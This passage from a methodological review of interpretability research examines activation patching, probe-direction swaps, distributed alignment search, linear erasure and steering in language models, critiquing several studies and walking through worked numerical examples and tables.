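In *Whether, Not Which*, a study of emotion, Keeman (2026) compared donors from the same class with donors from a different class. Language models classified texts into eight emotions. Some texts contained emotion words, such as "devastated". Others were vignettes by Keeman, a clinical psychologist, that conveyed an emotion only through the situation, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. Keeman copied activations between texts at the colon after "Answer" and counted a patch as successful if the prediction shifted towards the donor's emotion.

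The table gives the success rate at the best layer for each condition, in per cent. With eight emotions, chance is 12.5%.

| Donor and recipient | Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with emotion words | 75.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Both vignettes | 44.6 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Emotion words into vignette, same emotion | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Emotion words into vignette, different emotion | 100 | 100 | 100 |

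The last two rows show that, surprisingly, donors with a different emotion worked at least as well as donors with the same one. Keeman concludes that the patch transfers a signal that the text is emotionally significant, rather than a particular emotion, and that the model then infers the emotion from the vignette itself.

That conclusion conflicts with the stated measure of success. If a rage donor always shifts the prediction for a grief vignette towards rage, the patch carries information about which emotion the donor expressed. Keeman's reading holds only if the model still predicts grief. To settle this, the paper would need to report the predicted emotion before and after each patch.

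The difference between the two rows is also only one failure: there was one among the 8 same-emotion pairs (87.5%) and none among the 17 different-emotion pairs (100%). A single failure placed at random among the 25 pairs would fall in the same-emotion group 32% of the time. Keeman notes that the estimates are imprecise but that the direction was consistent across all six models in the study. That consistency is weaker evidence if the models all found the same pair difficult. Picking the best layer for each condition also tends to inflate rates from so few pairs.

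None of the four conditions used a neutral donor, although the study had 96 neutral texts. If patches transfer only emotional significance, rage and joy donors should work equally well and a neutral donor should fail. Without this comparison, we cannot tell whether the effect came from the donor's content or just from disturbing the activation. The colon also comes just before the model's answer, so the activation there probably includes the donor's answer. The data are too limited to establish that emotional significance and emotion category have separate causal roles.

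### Donors that carry a rule

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used larger samples and better controls. Each prompt contained three-token patterns that followed one of two rules. In an ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. The model then had to complete a new pattern. The tokens were arbitrary words, so their meanings could not help the model.

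Gemma 2-2B got 17% of ABA patterns right with one example and 99% with ten. Wessel copied the outputs of selected attention heads from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, using 200 pairs for each rule. Accuracy rose from 17% to 88% for ABA and from 57% to 93% for ABB.

The patch might have copied the donor's answer. Wessel argues that copying would have produced 99% accuracy rather than the observed 88%, and reports that patching only the heads that retrieve the answer token gave 67%. The argument is not conclusive, because an incomplete copy of the answer could also produce less than 99%.

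A control with shuffled tokens is more convincing, because the donor follows the same rule as the recipient but uses entirely different words, so copying its answer would give the wrong word. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads thought to carry the rule raised accuracy to 83% for ABA whether or not the tokens matched. For ABB, it raised accuracy to 83% with matched tokens and 81% with shuffled ones. Shuffled donors produced 69% of the matched effect for ABA in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. The heads seem to carry the rule itself in Llama, and a mixture of the rule and the particular tokens in the other two models.

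Wessel also patched into prompts with no examples, which contain no evidence for either rule. Gemma followed ABA in 1% of these prompts and ABB in 8%, so neither rule was a default. Patching 16 of the model's 208 heads raised accuracy to 56% with ABA donors and 73% with ABB donors. Gemma answered the same prompt differently depending on the donor's rule, while patching random heads outside the selected set left ABA accuracy below 1%. This is good evidence that the activations carry a signal for each rule. If ABB had been a default with no signal of its own, ABB donors should not have changed Gemma's output on prompts with no evidence for ABA.

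Without examples, patching the rule heads in Qwen raised ABA accuracy by only seven points from zero. Wessel therefore considered the ratio between shuffled and matched donors uninformative in this case and reported ABB instead.

### Controls for patching between prompts

A patch can move the output towards the donor's answer without transferring the intended property. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for this problem in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

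In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one attention head looked like a strong candidate for carrying the requested operation in questions about clock times. Removing it harmed performance on these questions, and information about the task was readable at the sites Quirke had selected. Restoring the head's original activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's activation from addition questions into subtraction questions. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, which on its own would suggest that the head had transferred addition.

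But donors that required the same operation as the recipient, in different wording, raised it by 1.338, and implausible answers rose too. The patch had moved a broad mixture of information about the donor prompt, and the apparent transfer of addition disappeared when compared with a control.

Quirke used several controls, and most have a counterpart in the living-things study.

| Quirke's control | In the living-things study | What a large effect would suggest |
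|---|---|---|
| Same operation, different wording | Another animal, or the otter in another template | The patch transfers general context |
| Same answer, different operation | A question with the same answer for a reason other than being alive | The patch transfers the answer |
| The recipient's own activation | The otter patched into itself | The code or procedure is faulty |
| Random change of matched size | A random vector of the same length as the change | Any disturbance of that size would do |

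None of the attention heads Quirke tested this way clearly transferred an operation, even when they passed the other tests. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task, and most results for heads are point estimates without confidence intervals. Quirke does not conclude that the models lack a transferable signal, because other components could carry it.

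A further experiment shows why a failed patch is hard to interpret. Quirke took a direction known to carry a task and added it to prompts that left the task unspecified, which raised success from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, adding the same direction left success at zero. A signal can therefore change the output when the prompt leaves the task open, yet be too weak to override competing evidence. If a tool's activation fails to change the answer for an otter, the researcher should also try it in a prompt about an "item" or a blicket before concluding that the activation carries no evidence. This works only if the output for the neutral noun can still move further towards "no".

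### What a whole-activation patch leaves open

Later layers can partly compensate for a patch. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when others stop working, and cite a study in which these backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. With compensation of that size, a patch that would otherwise have lowered the otter's logit difference by 8.0 would lower it by only 2.4. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a site is unimportant. Compensation could also distort the comparison of donors if it were stronger for invented words than for tools.

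If patching in a kettle's activation changes the answer for one otter prompt, this shows only that the activation at that site can affect the answer in that case, not how often it does. Even if the patch worked for all 20 animals in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 14%, by the same calculation as for templates.

The patch also replaces the whole activation, which can encode the donor noun's class, spelling and frequency, the surrounding sentence and sometimes the answer. A clear difference between "kettle" and "blicket" would be evidence that the kettle's activation carries something that supports "non-living". But the probe may read one direction in that activation while the network uses another, so the researcher would next patch only the probe's direction and leave the rest of the recipient's activation in place.

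## Swapping only the probe's direction or a learned subspace

To test whether the network uses what the probe reads, the researcher copies only the component of the donor's activation along the probe's direction. With *w* scaled to length 1, the patched activation is

*h*_patched = *h*_recipient + *w* [*w* · (*h*_donor − *h*_recipient)]

The part in square brackets is a single number, the distance from recipient to donor along *w*. Adding that multiple of *w* gives the recipient the donor's value in that direction and leaves all directions at right angles to *w* unchanged. The probe's score for the patched activation equals the donor's score, so after a swap from "kettle" the probe classifies the otter as non-living. The experiment tests whether the model's answer changes too.

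These invented results are for an otter prompt that starts at +4.0, with "kettle" as the donor.

| Part copied from the kettle's activation | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Everything | −7.2 |
| The probe's direction | −5.8 |
| Everything except the probe's direction | −1.1 |
| A random direction | 0.0 |
| A random direction with the same variance as the probe's | −0.3 |

Here the probe's direction carries most of the information at this site that affects the output. If swapping it had changed the output by only −0.3, the network might use something else in the activation, or it might use the probe's direction together with several others. If swapping one direction works but patching the whole activation fails, that is a warning sign.

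A random direction is a weak control because swapping it hardly changes the activation. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/4,096 of the squared distance between donor and recipient, so the swap typically moves the activation by about 1/64 of the distance between them. A better control is a direction at right angles to *w* along which the activations vary as much as along *w*. The researcher can find one by randomly mixing the activations' main axes of variation and keeping mixtures with the right variance. Otter and kettle may still differ less along the control direction than along *w*, so it also helps to scale the control's change to the same length as the change along *w*.

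A swap along *w* cannot test for a default. It copies only the probe's score, and tools and invented words had almost the same average score in the earlier results. "Kettle" and "blicket" donors therefore produce almost the same patched activation and almost the same effect, even if the network has evidence about tools. If whole-activation patches from the two donors have different effects, that evidence lies outside the probe's direction.

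### Probe weights and activation patterns

A direction that classifies well can be a poor one to swap, because a probe's weights also cancel noise. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first is the class signal, *c*, plus noise, *n*, and the second is a tenth of the same noise:

*h* = (*c* + *n*, 0.1*n*)

Here *c* is +1 for living things and −1 for non-living ones, and *n* varies from noun to noun, averaging zero in each class. The score *h*₁ − 10*h*₂ equals *c*, so a probe with weights (1, −10) classifies every noun correctly. It gives the second coordinate ten times as much weight as the first, although the second coordinate can't be used alone to predict the class.

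Now suppose the network's answer depends only on the first coordinate. The otter has *n* = 0.5 and the kettle has *n* = −0.3.

| Activation | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 1.500 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
| Kettle | −1.300 | −0.030 | −1.0 |
| Otter after a swap along the probe's direction | 1.480 | 0.248 | −1.0 |
| Otter after a swap along the first coordinate | −1.300 | 0.050 | −1.8 |

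The swap along the probe's direction completely reverses the probe's classification but barely changes the coordinate the network uses. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the class signal at this site.

The vector that shows how the activation changes with the class is the activation pattern. To calculate it, the researcher takes the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score. In this example it points along (1, 0), the same direction as the difference between the class averages. The researcher can also measure the change with *w* but apply it along the pattern, *a*:

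*h*_patched = *h*_recipient + *a* [*w* · (*h*_donor − *h*_recipient)] / (*w* · *a*)

This gives (−0.5, 0.05), which is what the otter's activation would be if its class changed and its noise stayed the same. However, a network may itself cancel the noise by computing *h*₁ − 10*h*₂, and then the swap along *w* works completely. The researcher should therefore try both *w* and the activation pattern.

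### Regularisation

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how ordinary fitting can produce this problem even when there is no useful noise to cancel. They studied regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. If *v* is one of the activations' main axes of variation, the probe's weight on it is

covariance of *v* with the target / (variance along *v* + *λ*/*n*)

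where *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is the strength of the ridge penalty, a form of regularisation that discourages large weights. With no penalty, an axis with very little variance can get a large weight from a small chance covariance with the target. The penalty prevents this because the denominator can never fall below *λ*/*n*.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". For pairs of people, they swapped the activations' components along one direction at the last token of the name, then compared the decade the model predicted with the donor's decade of birth. The learned direction in the table was trained on the results of swaps.

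| Direction | Probe's squared error | Squared error after swap, in decades | Variance along the direction | Angle to the learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Probe with ridge penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Learned from swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The error with no swap was also 13.7, so swapping the direction from the probe that fitted the data best had virtually no effect on the answer. Swapping the ridge probe's direction roughly halved the error. High variance alone does not explain this improvement, because the ridge direction had little overlap with the highest-variance axis, which had about 6,700 times as much variance.

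Testing on new people would have revealed the problem with the unpenalised probe here, since its error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process, however, the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out sequences, but swaps and steering along its directions still had almost no effect.

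Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions. They chose theirs on the same data they used to report the results, so the ridge figures may be slightly optimistic. Choosing the penalty on one set of pairs and testing it on another would avoid this. The study covers only one large language model, and its theory does not apply to the logistic probes that most researchers use for questions such as living versus non-living.

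### Learning a subspace from swaps

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a direction by training directly on the results of swaps. The researcher first hypothesises the steps of the computation. In the living-things study, the network might determine whether the noun is living and then use the result to answer the question. This hypothesis predicts the answer after every swap. Copying the "living" value from a kettle prompt into an otter prompt should change the answer to "no", while copying it from a beaver prompt should leave it as "yes".

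The search starts with a random subspace of *k* directions. If *Q* is a matrix whose columns are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the swap is

*h*_patched = *h*_recipient + *QQ*ᵀ(*h*_donor − *h*_recipient)

With *k* = 1, this is the one-direction formula. The researcher runs the model with the patched activation, measures the probability of the predicted answer, and adjusts *Q* by gradient descent to increase it. The network's weights stay fixed.

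The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. This measure also needs a baseline, because a swap that does nothing scores 0.50 if half the donors have the same class as the recipient and the model answers every original prompt correctly. The researcher should therefore report results for same-class and different-class donors separately.

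In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared DAS with probes and other methods on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, they swapped the activation's component along a single direction between "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" and measured whether the model's preference moved from "is" to "are". They trained each method on 400 pairs and tested it on 100 others, in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives the average change in logit difference towards the donor sentence's answer in the 1-billion-parameter model.

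| Source of the direction | Effect on the real task | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which is the standard way to cancel correlated noise. It had almost no effect even though it uses the labels, as expected from the two-coordinate example. But the covariance estimates for the larger models may also have been poor, because there were only 400 training pairs.

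The control replaced the correct answers with arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", and trained the directions again. DAS was good at producing these as well, so much of its advantage came from training on the model's output. It even found effects in a model that had only just been initialised. A linear probe's direction comes from the activations and labels alone, so a moderate effect from swapping it can be better evidence than a large effect from DAS. (The probe's adjusted figure exceeds its raw one because some control swaps made the intended word less likely.)

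### A swap that works through an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change the output as predicted without going through anything the network normally uses. Their example is a network that copies its input, *x*, to its output:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, although changing it would change the output. Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, so their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units.

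1. The donor minus the recipient is (4, 0, 4), and its component along the direction is 4/√2.
2. Adding that multiple of the direction changes the recipient by (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's.

The swap works perfectly without changing the third unit. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and uses that difference to activate the second, which never happens in an ordinary run.

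They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, where the model has to supply the right name. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, once in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and once in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden activation cannot affect anything later. As a check, they removed the part of the feed-forward direction that lies in those dimensions and repeated the swap with the rest.

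| Site | Part swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward layer | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward layer | Readable part of the direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | Readable part of the direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

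A 100% fall in the model's preference would leave it undecided between the names. In the feed-forward layer, swapping the learned direction removed nearly half the preference, although swapping the whole activation did not reduce it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its unreadable part was removed. In the residual stream, all three swaps reduced the preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction is faithful to the network's computation and the feed-forward one is an "interpretability illusion".

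Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have an unreadable part. In the three-unit network, they apply the check to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the faithful direction. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject the third unit.

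That figure comes from leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we scale it to length 1, as the swap formula requires, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. But the readable part of the misleading direction then also gives 5, so we still cannot use the check to tell the two directions apart. This network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and any swap along it copies the donor's output. GPT-2's feed-forward layer can pass on up to 768 dimensions, so the check can be more informative there.

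Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because they think a direction that changes 4.2% of answers has not captured the relevant information. They note that the logit difference can halve when an answer's probability drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2, however, the average logit difference started at about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect even if the answer rarely changes. Reporting both the logit difference and the share of answers changed avoids overstating or understating the effect.

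The objection matters for a probe generalisation claim whether or not "illusion" is the right word. A swap that works only by activating a normally inactive pathway shows how someone could control the network, but not how the network processes an ordinary sentence. The researcher should compare each one-direction swap with a whole-activation patch at the same site and check whether the swap pushes later activations outside their usual range, as Makelov and colleagues found the feed-forward swap did in GPT-2.

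### How flexible the mapping can be

DAS assumes that the information lies in a linear subspace. A non-linear map between the activations and the variables in the hypothesis might find information that a linear search misses. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. A perfect score with such a map would therefore be no evidence for the hypothesis.

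A successful linear swap is informative because the swap could have failed, but this evidence depends on assuming that the network encodes the property linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy without this assumption. The researcher should fix the type of map and the number of directions, *k*, before the final test, and run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Raising *k* makes the test less specific, and when *k* equals the number of dimensions in the activation, the swap is a whole-activation patch.

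### Testing swaps on new stimuli and answers

A learned subspace can overfit its training examples, just as a probe can. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues criticise this because such a direction may only return the donor's answer. They say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on different ones. The test examples also need to separate the property from its correlates.

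Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested for one such correlate, similarity. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and used DAS to find a subspace for whether the second noun is a kind of the first. In Gemma-2-9B, interchange intervention accuracy was 0.85 on ordinary held-out questions. It fell to 0.67 on questions where category and similarity conflicted, for example when the second noun named something similar to a bird that was not one. The other three models had similar drops. With a different measure of similarity, the drops were only three to five points.

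Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are entangled in these models. The models' own answers also followed similarity to some extent, so the lower accuracy after a swap may partly reflect how the models answer such questions, rather than a badly chosen subspace. Comparing it with the models' accuracy on the same questions without a swap would help separate these explanations.

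In *Test, then Route* (2026), Thavarasa and Sukumar held out the answer words. They wanted to know whether the network has a general mechanism for choosing between two outputs. Their prompts gave a rule, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, they learned a subspace meant to transfer this choice from prompts with the outputs reversed.

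The subspace had an accuracy of 1.00 on new prompts with "dog" and "cat", even with *k* = 1. Applied unchanged to prompts with "fox" and "owl", it had an accuracy of no more than 0.013 in any model. The first result alone would have looked like strong evidence for a general mechanism.

A search trained on one pair of words may succeed without finding a general subspace, so in Gemma-3-4B they also trained on "dog/cat" and "block/allow" together. Accuracy was 1.00 on both pairs but still below 0.01 on "fox/owl". On "flag/approve", whose meanings are close to "block/allow", it varied from 0.00 to 0.46 depending on *k*. The original subspace worked almost perfectly when they translated the rule into Tamil or Chinese and kept "dog" and "cat" as the answers, so a test that changed only the wording of the prompt would have missed the failure on other words.

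These results do not show that the models lack a general mechanism. The swaps were at the last token, in layers where the activation already reflected the answer word, so a subspace specific to those words is unsurprising. A set of earlier layers encoded whether the rule's condition was true, and patches there worked across several pairs of answer words. The main accuracy figures for the learned subspace come from 32 test prompts per model and one training run, although a larger repeat in Gemma-3-4B gave nearly the same result.

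For the living-things study, the researcher can use the same split of nouns and templates as for the probe, and choose the penalty and *k* along with the layer. In the final test, both the donor and recipient prompts should use new nouns in new templates. Some of these templates should ask for "A" or "B" instead of "yes" or "no", with the order of the options varied, so that a subspace tied to particular answer words will fail. For claims about wording, the sample size is again the number of templates, not the number of noun pairs.

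## Erasing the probe's direction and steering along it

Swaps copy values from real prompts, but many studies test a probe's direction without a donor, by removing it from the activation or by adding a multiple of it. With *w* scaled to length 1, removal is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

and steering is

*h*′ = *h* + *αw*

where *α* sets the strength of the push. Removal tests whether the output needs the information along *w*. For example, does the model stop answering "yes" about the otter? Steering tests whether adding to the activation along *w* can change the output, so that the model calls a kettle living. As with patching in both directions, a direction can pass one test and fail the other, for example when the network stores the class in two places.

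### Removing one direction can leave the information in place

Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy after removal as evidence that the model needed the property, and no drop as evidence that it didn't. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that both conclusions assume the removal erased the information. Training a new probe on the altered activations tests that assumption.

Jiang trained small networks of five types on three tasks. In the parity task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In a Mamba network, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.987. After Jiang removed that probe's direction, a new probe reached 0.988. Across all the tasks and network types, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 networks.

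Jiang explains this with a two-coordinate activation, *h* = (*y*, *y*), where *y* is +1 for living things and −1 for non-living ones. The probe in this example uses only the first coordinate, so *w* = (1, 0).

1. The otter's activation is (1, 1), and removal changes it to (0, 1).
2. The kettle's activation is (−1, −1), and removal changes it to (0, −1).
3. The old probe now gives both nouns a score of 0, but a new probe can separate them perfectly with the second coordinate.

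If the later layers use the first coordinate, the model's answers become much less accurate even though the information is still present. The answers stay the same if the later layers use the second coordinate, even though the model depends entirely on the property.

Jiang correctly concludes that neither a large drop nor a drop near zero shows whether the model needed the property. But if removing *w* causes a far larger drop than removing comparable random directions, the network was probably using something along *w*. A drop near zero is much less informative, because any network with a spare copy of the information would produce it.

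The example also suggests that the difference between the class averages is a better direction to remove. The averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their difference points along (1, 1). Removing that direction turns every activation into (0, 0), so no probe can separate the classes. In general, removing *w* makes the class averages equal only if *w* is parallel to the difference between them. Jiang's probes used logistic regression, which often gives a different direction.

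### Removing directions until a new probe fails

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes one direction after another:

1. Train a linear probe and remove its direction from all the activations.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction too.
3. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.
4. Run the network with all of these directions removed, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

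Jiang reports the damage as a share of the accuracy above chance:

loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On parity and a task about rearranging three objects, removing one direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. INLP reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, while removing the random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. INLP therefore made the representations seem essential, although they had looked irrelevant when only one direction was removed.

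Jiang repeated the parity test on two pretrained language models after further training on the task. The table gives averages over four training runs, with standard deviations for the losses.

| | Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy before removal | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Directions removed | 140 | 255 |
| New probe's accuracy after removal (chance is 0.5) | 0.538 | 0.635 |
| Loss from INLP | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.89 ± 0.19 |
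| Loss from random directions | 0.024 | 0.013 |

The gap between INLP and the random directions is large, but the losses varied widely between runs, and most of the erasures were incomplete. Across both tasks that Jiang tried in these models, the new probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before INLP reached its limit of 256 directions. On the other task, counting open brackets, removing random directions produced a loss of 0.418 in Pythia, because 256 directions are a third of its activation's dimensions.

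The random directions also match the INLP directions only in number, not in variance, so some of the loss could be general damage. Jiang did match variance when testing single directions, and removing the random controls there caused almost no loss. However, the appendix gives single-direction losses on parity of 19% for the small Mamba and 32% for the small transformer, which are hard to reconcile with the 4.9% maximum in the main text. The contrast between removing one direction and removing many may therefore be smaller than it looks.

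Jiang removed 23 directions from the last of four layers in a small Mamba network. A new probe then scored 0.514, which indicated complete linear erasure, but the network solved the task as well as before. Because this was the last layer, the answer had probably survived in a form that the final steps could use but a linear probe could not read. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that linear erasure does not make an activation independent of the property, so its evaluation includes non-linear probes. A researcher who finds no effect after erasure should also use non-linear probes before concluding that the network does not need the property.

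### Amnesic probing and general damage

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the practice of erasing a property and measuring the effect on a model's behaviour. They used INLP to erase grammatical properties from BERT's final activations and tested how well it still predicted words. A probe identified broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 92.3% accuracy. Erasing them lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe also identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing those did not lower word-prediction accuracy. The model had apparently finished using that information before the final layer, or never used it.

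To check whether the erasure had removed too much other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully after erasing broad parts of speech, but reached only 73.8% after erasing grammatical relations such as subject and object, so that erasure must have removed other useful information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two methods of greater precision in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives word accuracy in per cent after each erasure, with accuracy after erasing the same number of random directions in brackets. The intact model scored 94.1%.

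| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more harm than INLP. INLP used 779 directions for grammatical relations, more than the 768 dimensions in BERT's activation, so neither procedure could have left much of the activation intact. Mean projection needed only 41 directions, one for each type of relation. The model seems to use all three properties, but much less than the INLP results suggest.

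Mean projection removes the direction from the average of all the other classes to the average of each class. *LEACE* (2023) makes the smallest change that leaves no covariance between the activations and the labels. For two classes, its formula reduces to

*h*′ = *h* − *δ* [*v* · (*h* − *m*)] / (*v* · *δ*)

where *δ* is the difference between the class averages, *v* holds the weights from linear discriminant analysis, and *m* is the overall average. It measures the class with the weights but changes the activation along the difference of means, as in the earlier example with two coordinates. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simply deleting one direction gives the same result when the activations average zero, have the same variance in every direction and are uncorrelated. Real activations rarely meet these conditions.

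In the living-things study, LEACE is a better starting point than INLP because it changes each activation along only one direction. The researcher should still train a new probe and test it on new nouns, because the averages come from a limited sample and, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes, equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5.

Training new probes at later layers is also worthwhile. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes at later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The network had rebuilt much of the information, perhaps from forms that the linear erasure had missed. So if erasing a property at one layer leaves the answer unchanged, that is weak evidence that the answer does not depend on the property.

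### The extraction method can decide the result

A 2026 forum post describes tests of detection, steering and removal for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The author found directions by difference of means and by logistic regression, and reports that they all detected the behaviour and could steer it, but that removing them gave mixed results.

| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic direction |
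|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Increased it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The difference of means for Mistral had an AUROC of only 0.49, so the claim that every direction detected the behaviour is too strong. The other results do show that a direction that works for detection and steering may not work for removal. The author suggests that a difference of means can mostly reflect something that accompanies the behaviour, such as formality. In Gemma, removing the largest source of variation within the classes before computing the direction changed the effect from an increase of 3 points to a decrease of 17.

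The post treats removing a direction as the test that proves the model uses it. But it does not report training new probes after removal, so removing the logistic direction may have failed to reduce sycophancy because another copy of the information remained. Removing the difference-of-means direction did reduce sycophancy in the same model, which fits that explanation.

The effect of steering also depends on how the researcher finds the direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions ranging from a linear discriminant to the difference of means in three models. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, steering along the best probe's direction moved the model's preference for true answers only 21–64%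 as far as steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well, but largely because the probing and steering texts differed. As with swaps, the researcher should therefore try the difference of means as well as the probe's direction.

A very weak probe may not be worth testing in this way. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed one direction from each of three models to see whether they would flip their answers less often. The direction with a probe score of 0.632 was statistically significant against shuffled labels, but removing it had no effect. Removing the one with a score of 0.710 also had no effect, while removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. The paper concludes that a probe's quality predicts its causal relevance better than its significance does.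 Differences between the models could also explain the pattern, though.

### Steering across templates

Steering can work even when researchers cannot decode the answer from the activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without worked examples. To find one, Nadaf took the average activation at the end of prompts with correct examples and subtracted the average for prompts without any. The study covered six models and 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, with eight templates per task.

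Vectors from one template usually worked in others. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms was 0.74 in the original template and in new ones. Accuracy on translation into Spanish fell from 0.83 to 0.66. Transfer between different styles, such as a question and a formula, was as good as transfer within a style. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic because Nadaf reports results from the best layer and strength for each task. To apply the same design, the living-things study would extract the direction in one template and steer in another, with the layer and strength fixed beforehand.

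Nadaf also tried to read each answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, ten allowed steering but not decoding, and three allowed the reverse. In the clearest case, steering gave the right capital city 88% of the time, but the logit lens ranked it among the ten most likely words in at most 5.6% of prompts. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry processing instructions rather than answers.

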